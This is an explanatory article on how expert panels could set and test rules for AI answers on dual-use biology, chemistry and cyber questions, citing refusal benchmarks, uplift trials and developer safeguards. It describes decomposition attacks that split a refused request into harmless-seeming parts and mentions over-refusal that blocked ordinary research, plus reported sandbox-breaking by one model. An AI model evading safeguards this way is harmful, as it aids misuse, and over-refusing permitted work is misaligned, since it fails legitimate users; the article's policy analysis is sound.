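# Expert panels that decide what AI systems may answer in biology, chemistry and cyber security

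## What an acceptable answer is and why experts are asked

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about biology, chemistry and computer security from almost anyone. Most of these questions are harmless, but a few concern how a dangerous pathogen spreads, how a toxic chemical forms or how a software flaw works. The system must respond to each one immediately, by answering in full, answering in part (for example, giving the general principle without the working details) or refusing. An acceptable answer is a response that a rule set beforehand allows the system to give to a specified kind of user. One way to set the rule is to ask a panel of scientists to judge cases. Structured expert elicitation does this with a fixed procedure for asking for, recording and combining their judgements.

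Dual-use knowledge, which is useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, makes it hard to decide what an AI system may answer. Methods for making vaccines can also help someone engineer a harmful virus, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio notes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), better help with chemical synthesis helps people make poisons as well as medicines. The overlap is even closer in computer security, where defenders and attackers both have to start by finding a flaw.

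Biologists were debating this long before chatbots existed. United States policy uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science work that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues apply that experience to AI in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They advise evaluators to look at what a model enables a person to do, and they distrust lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow but miss new techniques. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly argues that governance should be based on risk, for which the scientific field and the vocabulary of a request are poor substitutes. The user's profession does not determine whether an answer is acceptable either. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described five cases in which scientists had used the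 chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, as Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report*.

Over-refusal is withholding an answer that the system should give under the rule. Any sensible rule lets a system help a graduate student work out why her PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, keeps failing. It also lets the system tell a parent which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, or tell a shop owner whether a newly published flaw affects his website and how to install the repair. A system that refuses these questions because they contain words like "toxic" or "flaw" is over-refusing. Under-refusal is giving an answer that the system should withhold, such as helping a stranger make a pathogen more dangerous, produce a chemical weapon or break into someone else's server.

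Both errors can be judged only against a rule, and developers do not appear to share one. For *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts of graded risk in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of 15 prompts, which the testers had included because every model should refuse them. So wide a range in refusal rates means that developers follow very different rules or enforce them very unevenly. The results do not show which model comes closest to the right rule.

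### Why measurement does not settle the matter

There have been too few biological attacks to find the right rule by counting attacks with and without AI help. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks in history. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 between 1970 and 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors*, which counts differently, lists 565 events from 1990 through 2020, of which 434 involved chemical agents and 123 biological ones. The second biological total is almost four times the first despite covering a shorter period, so the number depends on what is counted as an event. Many attempts also fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed ten times to attack a city with biological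 agents. All these counts also end before the public had chatbots, so they can't show what a chatbot adds.

Cyber attacks are common, but it is hard to tell whether a rise in recorded attacks comes from AI assistance or from defenders getting better at detecting them.

Researchers cannot run experiments on real misuse, so they study stand-ins. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All participants had the internet, and half also had leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

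Nine successes are too few to show that AI had no effect. The result is compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often. Participants with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold gain, again with a range that includes no gain. By contrast, for work done on a computer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with a range (2.63 to 6.87) well above no effect.

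The two results are compatible, because handling cells and solving problems on a screen are different skills. But neither study's participants wanted to hurt anyone or had to obtain controlled materials without attracting attention. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Anyone setting a rule today must therefore extrapolate from harmless tasks to harmful ones and from older models to newer ones. This takes judgement, which is the main reason to ask people who know the laboratory work.

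### What expertise covers

Deciding whether an answer is acceptable involves the factual question of how much it helps, and whom, and the value question of how much risk is worth how much benefit.

An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose a million people a year ask a certain question about viruses, and one of them means harm. Suppose the answer raises that person's chance of success from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand. Answering then leads to one additional attack every ten thousand years, on average, and helps 999,999 people a year. Refusing seems absurd on those figures alone, but if the attack would kill ten million people, answering adds a thousand expected deaths a year and no longer seems reasonable. A virologist can improve several of these estimates, above all the change in the chance of success, because she knows which step beginners get wrong and whether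 the answer would get them past it. How many people intend harm is more a question for those who study terrorism. Training in virology doesn't settle how many delayed experiments one avoided death is worth, or whether a very small chance of catastrophe deserves more weight than its expected deaths suggest.

In April 2026 the New York Times reported that biosecurity experts, some of whom AI companies had hired to test their products, had obtained detailed and dangerous answers from several chatbots. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman called one exchange "chilling", while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Alex Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act,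 as Futurism reports in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. Whether such answers enable real harm is a factual question that better evidence could in principle settle.

Other scientists in the same debate worry that restrictions will slow medicine. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a summary of a feature in the journal Nature, describes both calls for strict gatekeeping and the fear that clumsy safeguards will stall research, particularly for poorly funded groups that rely on open software. This disagreement is also partly factual. Working researchers know better than security specialists how much a refusal hinders their work, which is a reason to want both on a panel. Once everyone agrees on the effects, the remaining choice is about values, and there an expert's vote has no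 more authority than any other informed citizen's. Experts still hold views on that choice, so unless the procedure separates those views from factual judgements, a vote to refuse may mean that the answer would help an attacker a great deal, or only that the voter is cautious.

### Setting a rule, testing it and enforcing it

Experts can take part in three easily confused stages of this work: setting the rule for what a system may tell whom, writing test questions under that rule, and grading whether responses followed it. In BioTIER, a test of refusals in biology by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), the team defined the risk categories itself, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and three AI models vote on whether each response is a refusal. The specialists had to reach consensus on which questions to include, not on the rule. Agreement among question writers or graders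 is therefore no evidence that the rule is a good one. Developers who use the test seem aware of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's score with the caution that it reflects one specified policy for general users, and that a high refusal rate doesn't account for the burden refusals place on legitimate users.

A rule also has to take effect somewhere in the system. The industry's own map of the options is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025); the Forum is an association of leading AI developers. It groups safeguards against biological misuse by five functions:

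| Function | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Removing hazardous documents from the training data | Useful biology goes with them |
| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse | Further training can undo it, and clever prompts get round it |
| Detection and intervention | Filters on questions and answers | Users can split a request into innocent-looking pieces; filters also block real research |
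| Access control | Checking who holds the account | Stolen identities pass; privacy suffers |
| Support for outside defences | Helping DNA suppliers to screen orders | Not every supplier screens |

The taxonomy also groups safeguards by whether they work inside the model, in the software around it, or in society at large. In July 2025 every member firm's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring, but the Forum still classed identity checks for sensitive capabilities as experimental or proposed. The Forum did not say which combination of safeguards works best.

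Which rules are worth writing for a panel depends on where they will be enforced. Tiered access, which gives verified users answers that anonymous users do not get, requires some check on the account. Deleting documents from the training data cannot provide tiered access, because it removes the knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers.

### Where structured elicitation comes from

Other fields faced the same lack of measurements earlier. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) traces the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, to work in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation. Experts on a Delphi panel answer independently, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Nuclear safety became a major use of expert elicitation because engineers cannot destroy reactors to find out how often they fail. For NUREG-1150,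 a risk study of five American nuclear plants published in 1990, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Medicine uses Delphi panels too, mostly to write guidance for doctors where clinical trials are missing or conflict.

A structured exercise has to justify the extra money and time it takes, because an ordinary expert meeting is cheaper and much quicker. In a meeting, the first person to name a figure influences the others' estimates, the most senior person's view counts for more than their argument deserves, and the minutes usually record a conclusion without showing who doubted it and why. In a structured exercise, everyone judges the same question in writing before hearing anyone else. The organisers circulate reasons without names and decide in advance how to combine the ratings. An outsider can later trace how the panel reached its result and see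 how far its members disagreed.

Lorenz and Fritz say the method reduces some forms of individual bias. They are probably right to claim no more than that, because if all the panellists share a mistaken belief, their independent answers will only repeat it. The method is also slow and expensive. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

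The nuclear precedent is also an imperfect match, because experts in the reactor study supplied estimates and left the regulator to decide how much risk from a reactor the public should bear. A panel that has to say whether an AI system should answer a question about a virus must estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable in a single judgment.

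## Wording the question that the panel judges

Suppose a panel is asked, "May an AI system discuss this pathogen?" One virologist pictures a nurse asking about symptoms and votes yes. Another pictures a stranger asking how to make the pathogen spread more easily and votes no. They may agree completely about both cases, but the record shows a split panel, which a developer can't use. The result would be no more useful if both had pictured the nurse, because their recorded agreement would also cover the stranger's question.

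Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, made the same complaint about safety testing. They wrote that asking whether an AI tool raises the risk of "bioweapons planning" is ambiguous, leaves out relevant risks and is hard to apply to anything except a language model. Older research rules have a similar weakness. American policy asks scientists whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, list this among the vague standards that lead reviewers to treat similar cases differently. Using expert reviewers only partly solves the problem, because even a virologist can't supply facts that the question leaves out.

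### Building an item

An item is one case put to the panel, and it needs to specify enough that every reader pictures the same request. Six fields cover most of what to specify: the topic, the stage of work, the level of detail, the kind of user, the stated purpose, and whether the system only writes text or also uses tools.

In an easy case, an anonymous user who mentions an exam asks how laboratories grow a virus that causes mild colds, and the system explains the general principle in text. Almost any panel would allow a full answer. The table changes one field of this case at a time. Its rulings are invented but plausible.

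| Field | Easy case | Changed to | Plausible new ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | A virus that causes mild colds | A virus that could cause a pandemic | General terms only |
| Stage of work | Growing the virus | Making it spread more easily | Refuse everyone |
| Level of detail | General principle | Help with a failing experiment | Still a full answer for a cold virus; verified users only for a pandemic virus |
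| Kind of user | Anonymous | Member of a verified laboratory | No change, since everyone already gets a full answer |
| Stated purpose | Exam | Hurting people | Refuse |
| Text or tools | Text only | Running the work in an automated laboratory | Verified users only |

The stage of work often matters more than the topic. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) divides the handling of a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating special equipment. He wants experts to assess how often each component is used for harmless and harmful purposes. He notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves, so experts can sometimes divide a hazard in this way. In computer security, two requests about the same flaw could get different answers depending on the stage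 of work. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw by using it.

A user's stated purpose should count more when it is bad than when it is good. Anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher, so an unchecked claim should give them access to very little extra information. People have much less reason to falsely say they want to hurt someone, so a system can take that at face value.

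Tools need a separate field because a person who receives only text still has to do the work. Pannu and colleagues describe language models that direct laboratory robots, and automated laboratories that researchers can rent remotely. A user whose model is connected to such equipment may not need the manual skill that the panel assumed when it judged the text harmless.

A question with six fields and three settings for each has 729 versions, and a panellist who spent two minutes on each version would need more than 24 hours. Changing one field at a time from a single starting case reduces the number to 13, but it misses combinations where two changes together matter more than either alone, such as detailed help with a pandemic virus. Organisers therefore have to choose which combinations to add, and their choice partly determines what the panel can find.

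### What the panel can rule

A panel can allow a full answer, an answer in general terms only, an answer to verified users only, or no answer at all. The second option limits what the answer contains and the third limits who receives it, so the four options don't form a single scale from permissive to strict. A panellist who would give anonymous users an outline and verified laboratories the full protocol has no option that matches that view.

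It is cleaner to ask two questions about each item: how much may an anonymous user receive, and how much may a verified user receive? Panellists answer each with "everything", "general terms" or "nothing". They can still give any of the four rulings, and the panellist with the mixed view can now record it. Items also no longer need to specify the kind of user, so panellists don't have to work out what "verified users only" means for a user who is already verified.

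"General terms" needs a definition too. Without one, two panellists can choose the same ruling and have very different answers in mind.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to train this middle ruling into its models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that when models learn only to comply or refuse, the wording of a request can change their decision. The researchers gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two prompts that asked for the same information about setting off fireworks. It answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister.

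Safe-completion training directs the model's attention to what its answer would contain. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without working details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practises on prompts and receives a reward for each response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. For example, a detailed answer that is perfectly helpful (1) but mildly breaks the policy (0.5) earns 0.5. A general answer that follows the policy (1) and is fairly helpful (0.7) earns 0.7, so the model learns to prefer it. An answer that severely violates the policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also earns little, because it is unhelpful.

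The safety score depends on a written policy, and a panel's ruling would go into that policy. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing uses a test of "meaningful facilitation", which is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act through instructions, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. The model may answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. Once a user clearly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy otherwise allows. This defines "general terms" better than most panels would at first, but judging whether a response "materially" lowers the barrier still requires someone who knows which step is hard.

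Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. In one comparison, the models differed only in safety training. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was as safe as the refusal-trained model and scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. The difference looks larger between the two released models, which also differ in much more than their safety training. A grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's.

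Another AI model did most of this grading. Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on prompts about illicit behaviour, but OpenAI recruited them for their record in knowledge work, which need not include laboratory experience. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to follow a policy while helping more, but weak evidence that the policy allows and forbids the right answers in biology.

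OpenAI appears to have extended the method since then without replacing it. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra still reports progress in completing unsafe requests safely. It also describes training that lets the company move the refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high-risk, so that the model withholds more kinds of dual-use content from them. Whether an answer is acceptable therefore depends on the user's account as well as the answer's content. In academic work, *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between answering and refusing where it is and tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

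### Verifying the user

The text of an answer doesn't show who will use it. Wybitul uses the term "grey zone" for requests that are harmless from one person and harmful from another, and he proposes to decide them by checking who is asking. The system would refuse these requests unless the user had the right credentials. Developers and outside experts would sort content into categories and set a check for each. In his sketch for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Software would classify each output as the model writes it and check whether the user may see it.

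Wybitul argues that verification is almost entirely beneficial for questions that a system would otherwise refuse, because a researcher can accept the refusal as before or go through the check. But the proposal would also require verification for some questions that systems now answer without it, which would burden legitimate users. Based on a keyword search of the topics in a million Claude conversations, Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The same method puts all biology at 2.98%, so the rule would cover more than a quarter of biology conversations. Microbiologists could find the check a daily nuisance even if its overall effect looks trivial to the company.

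Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs less than two dollars per user. The larger problems are privacy and fairness. The system links a person's name to sensitive questions, and some countries don't issue the certificates it would require. His example may be too strict, since immunology courses cover viral surface proteins and few of their students hold a biosafety certificate. Credentials also don't reveal a scientist's intentions.

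His framework was an untested proposal, but OpenAI now runs something similar for organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Independent researchers have no organisation to apply through. Organisations must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, under trusted access in April 2026, at first only for business customers in the United States, as The Decoder reported. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait until 11 September.

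A panel that rules "verified users only" also has to specify which verification gives access to which content. In August 2026 OpenAI created two tiers for people who defend computer systems. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber guardrails around the model, and the higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives them a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that, on a set of sensitive requests chosen by OpenAI, Sol completed 1.5% for general users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the outer guardrails made little difference for Blue users on these requests, presumably because Sol's own training still led it to refuse.

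### Topics, prompts and graded categories

Organisers can ask a panel about broad topics or about the exact text of prompts. A ruling on a topic covers thousands of requests, but panellists have to fill in the missing details themselves. Exact prompts leave them less to assume, but each ruling covers only one prompt. Developers need a rule for millions of requests, and no panel can read more than a few hundred. The fireworks example also shows that a small change in wording can change a model's response, and panellists may be just as sensitive to tone. Tests made of prompts need some grouping too. BioTIER, for example, has benign, dual-use and high-risk sets, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

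Items built from fields are a compromise. To check how well one works, organisers can write five prompts that fit it and mix them in with the other items. If panellists allow the item but refuse two of its prompts, the item covers cases that differ in a way the fields don't capture, and the organisers should split it.

Graded categories are another way to generalise. The five Biosecurity Data Levels, which Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in February 2026, sort data about pathogens by what an AI model could learn from them:

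| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viral families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
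| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viral families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Traits enhanced beyond those of natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure facility and take away only results that had passed a check.

Bloomfield and colleagues keep some of the vagueness they criticise. They define each restricted level by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to enable, which is almost the wording they fault in American research policy. They recognise this and want an expert board to turn the levels into objective rules that name viral families, types of data and quantities. They also call the scheme a set of hypotheses. They assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for dangerous capabilities,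 but some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If that approach works widely, they would have to revise the levels.

The levels grade data, not answers, so a panel could use their order for its topic field but not their access rules. A chatbot can explain in a sentence why some variants spread faster without revealing any BDL-4 data. Advice on rescuing a failed experiment might help an attacker a great deal and contain no pathogen data. Mistakes also last longer with data than with answers. Nobody can recall a dataset from the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes, while a developer can change what its chatbot answers within days.

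Panels could also copy the proposal's exception for outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing then saves lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic. The same issue arises for chatbots, since an outbreak brings many legitimate questions about a pathogen that few people asked about the month before. None of the six fields records whether there is an outbreak, so organisers should either add this to the item or state that the ruling lapses in an outbreak.

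### Harmless parts that add up

Some requests do harm only in combination. Suppose a harmful task requires five pieces of knowledge and fails if any one is missing. No single answer makes the task possible, so a careful panel could rule "answer fully" on all five requests and release everything the task requires. Wybitul describes attackers who exploit this by breaking a question that a system would refuse into mundane ones that it answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

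A panel can't practically rate every combination of items, since twenty items make 190 pairs and 15,504 sets of five. It can instead start from the harmful task, list its components, and look for one that an attacker can't do without and legitimate users seldom need. Restricting that component blocks the task with little harm to legitimate users. Wybitul concedes that some harmful tasks may consist entirely of knowledge that harmless work also requires, in which case any restriction hurts researchers.

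A panel can also rate the same request when it comes from a user who has already received answers to two related ones. This takes the accumulated information into account, but the ruling is useful only if the system tracks what each user has asked. OpenAI's stricter boundary for flagged users is one way to act on such a record. An attacker can still spread the questions over several accounts, which identity checks make harder, or over several companies' systems, where no single developer sees all the questions.

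## Choosing the panel

An item might describe an anonymous user who keeps failing to grow a virus and wants help finding the mistake. Every panellist will then picture the same request, but each will judge it based on their own knowledge.

### What each kind of member knows

Laboratory scientists can judge whether an answer would fix a failing experiment. Much of their skill is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing and can't easily write it down. After twenty years at the bench, they may also have forgotten what beginners find hard. Their knowledge is also narrow, and a specialist in influenza may never have handled the virus in the item. They have also had little reason to study how attackers work.

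Biosecurity and arms-control specialists know where past weapons programmes got stuck, and their advice has already shaped one developer's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it consulted experienced people from the consultancy Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere. It learned that making such weapons takes much knowledge, often fails and frequently has a bottleneck, and that AI would help mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period. Anthropic therefore did not design these safeguards to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

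These specialists see less of ordinary research, where someone asking for help with a failed culture is usually a student with a contaminated flask. They also disagree with each other. In a background paper printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Yong-Bee Lim writes that some experts consider biological weapons inevitable, while others see significant barriers to developing them. If organisers recruit from only one of these groups, that choice may determine the panel's result in advance.

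Intelligence and law-enforcement analysts know who has tried to obtain dangerous materials and how those people were detected. But the analysts study cases that came to official attention, which exclude attackers who went undetected and the millions of users who mean no harm.

Clinicians and teachers see the harm that refusals do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic had accepted many false alarms so that it could release the model early. A doctor could have told the company which of the blocked questions patients most needed answered, though she might not recognise a dangerous request for laboratory help.

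AI engineers know which rules a system can enforce and how users get round them, but they often can't tell whether a biological answer is dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), most red-teamers, the people a company asks to attack its own safeguards, lack the expertise to judge biological risk, and most biologists have little experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI uses both groups and pairs them for its most sophisticated tests. Engineers can also warn a panel when its evidence is out of date. At the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists report, one participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

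It makes more sense to ask each group about what it knows best than to ask everyone the same question and count their votes equally. Scientists can estimate how much an answer would help a beginner, analysts can estimate how many users mean harm, and clinicians and teachers can estimate how much harm a refusal would do. Organisers can then give the whole panel those estimates before it rates the item. They can also give more weight to members who have answered test questions accurately.

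### Size, selection and drop-out

Guides to the Delphi method give no formula for panel size. Published panels commonly have 10 to 50 members, and the usual advice is to recruit more when members come from several disciplines. A larger panel is more likely to reflect the majority view among experts. Suppose 60% of all qualified experts would refuse an item. If organisers draw a panel at random from all qualified experts, most of its members will vote against refusal 27% of the time with 9 members, 15% with 25 and 7% with 51.

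Real panels do worse than this because organisers invite people they have heard of. A mixed panel may also have fewer independent votes than members. If only five of 25 members understand the technical point and the other 20 follow them, the risk of a wrong majority is 32%, the same as for a panel of five.

Organisers should write down their selection criteria before they send invitations. Common criteria are years of experience, publications and nomination by colleagues, and each favours some candidates over others. Publication counts favour senior academics over the technicians who do much of the bench work, and over people from defence laboratories who can't publish. Nomination by colleagues tends to produce a panel of people who already agree. For this subject, a better criterion might be recent hands-on work with the kind of task in the item. Few people will also know AI well. Oliver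 Stephenson makes this point in another paper in the Federation of American Scientists report, and notes how hard it is to keep up with both fields. It is easier to recruit biologists and engineers who can explain things to each other.

Members also leave between rounds. Methods guides often suggest keeping at least 70% of the panel from one round to the next, but a panel of 25 that loses 30% of its members twice ends with about 12 people. Who leaves matters even more. Suppose 12 of 20 members vote to refuse an item and eight vote to answer it. If four of the eight drop out, the share for refusal rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. Reporting only the final percentage makes this look like growing agreement. Organisers can guard against this by publishing the last ratings of everyone who left and recalculating the result with them included.

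### Who decides today

Developers currently decide what their AI systems may answer, with advice from experts they choose. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 post that specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism, along with academic researchers, helped shape its understanding of the threat, its capability tests and its usage policies. People with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check the evaluation data. OpenAI names some institutions it works with, including Los Alamos National Laboratory and the American and British government institutes that test AI models, but it identifies most of the experts only by field. In the post, OpenAI doesn't give the number of experts or describe where they disagreed with one another or with the company.

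OpenAI makes the final decisions internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses the remaining risk of a high-risk launch and advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. The post also says that the default for the general public will deliberately err on the side of caution. It presents this choice, which trades one group's interests against another's, as the company's own.

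Anthropic keeps its rules for biology in what it calls a constitution. The 2025 version sorted uses into those that are prohibited, those that could be permissible but relate to the threats that concern the company, and those that are clearly permissible. An AI model wrote examples of each, and Anthropic used them to train classifiers, the programs that block answers. A panel's rulings would fit well in such a document.

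In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5 after taking advice from "a diverse range of experts", some of them outside the company, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The phrase leaves out how many experts there were and whether they agreed. Anthropic said the change cut biology blocks by about 85%. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, though it still blocked most biology research tasks. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic therefore sets the rule and decides who qualifies for an exception.

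Experts play a larger part in judging how dangerous a model is. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for those that could help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model only in CB-1, partly because its weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. The company had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with that conclusion but finds that it relied heavily on possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons, so a majority could be reversed if one of them changed their mind.

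The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had reported outside tests of the same model's ability to do AI research. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security names three outside testers (the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR), but it does so in a passage about the model's own unsafe behaviour, so this is weak evidence that anyone outside Anthropic checked the biological findings.

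Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.2 gives more detail about its expert exercise. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results for two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. A panel with a consensus rule has to set that number before it sees any results.

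### A workshop compared with a panel

Experts also meet outside the companies. RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, brought together about 25 experts from government, industry and research during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, the organisers sent questionnaires beforehand and ran three sessions, on risk thresholds, research priorities and collaboration. Participants strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a measurable warning sign to a response agreed in advance. They also proposed eight actions, including international standards and more investment in measuring risk.

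The workshop's size and mix of participants would suit a Delphi panel, and its questionnaires resemble a first round. But it produced themes and recommendations that would not help a developer decide whether to assist the user with the failing virus culture. People can also support a call for better standards while disagreeing about every standard, which is harder when they must each rate the same item. A workshop is still a sensible first step, because organizers can use it to identify which questions to put to a panel and who should sit on it.

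### Conflicts of interest

An AI company that pays for a panel may want permissive rulings, because refusals annoy customers. It may also want strict ones, to protect itself from blame after an attack. A company that sells a special product to verified laboratories could gain from the ruling "verified users only". Experts who hope for more consulting work may lean towards whatever they think the client wants. But payment doesn't guarantee their silence, as some of the experts behind the New York Times report of April 2026 had worked for AI companies.

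Scientists have interests too. A virologist who uses a chatbot every day would lose time under a strict rule, and her colleagues might blame her for the rule. A biosecurity specialist's grants depend on other people taking the threat seriously. Advocacy groups can also shape a discussion when they pay for it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, funded the Federation of American Scientists roundtable of more than 50 experts, and one of its staff wrote one of the three papers prepared for participants. The report discloses all this and says its views aren't necessarily the funder's, but a paper that everyone reads beforehand can still set the starting point for the discussion.

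Excluding everyone with an interest would leave very few people who understand the subject. It is more practical to have members declare their interests, pay them a fixed fee through an independent body, and let them publish dissents without the sponsor's permission. Organisers can also recalculate each ruling without the votes of members who stood to gain from it. If the ruling stays the same, those votes did not decide it, although the members' arguments may still have influenced others.

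### Secrecy

Members without a security clearance can't see classified intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon. Limiting the panel to people with clearance would solve this but exclude most clinicians, teachers and foreign scientists. Analysts with clearance could instead give the panel a short unclassified statement, such as "assume that small groups with university training in biology are looking for this kind of help", which the other members would have to take on trust. Organisers can at least ask for ratings before and after the statement, so that readers can see how much the ratings depend on it.

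If a panel publishes a detailed list of restricted topics, attackers can learn from it which steps experts consider important. Anthropic withholds details of the threats it has prioritised to avoid encouraging attempts. Keeping the results secret gives limited protection, because anyone can ask a chatbot many questions and note which ones it refuses. Secrecy also prevents other scientists from finding mistakes in the rulings.

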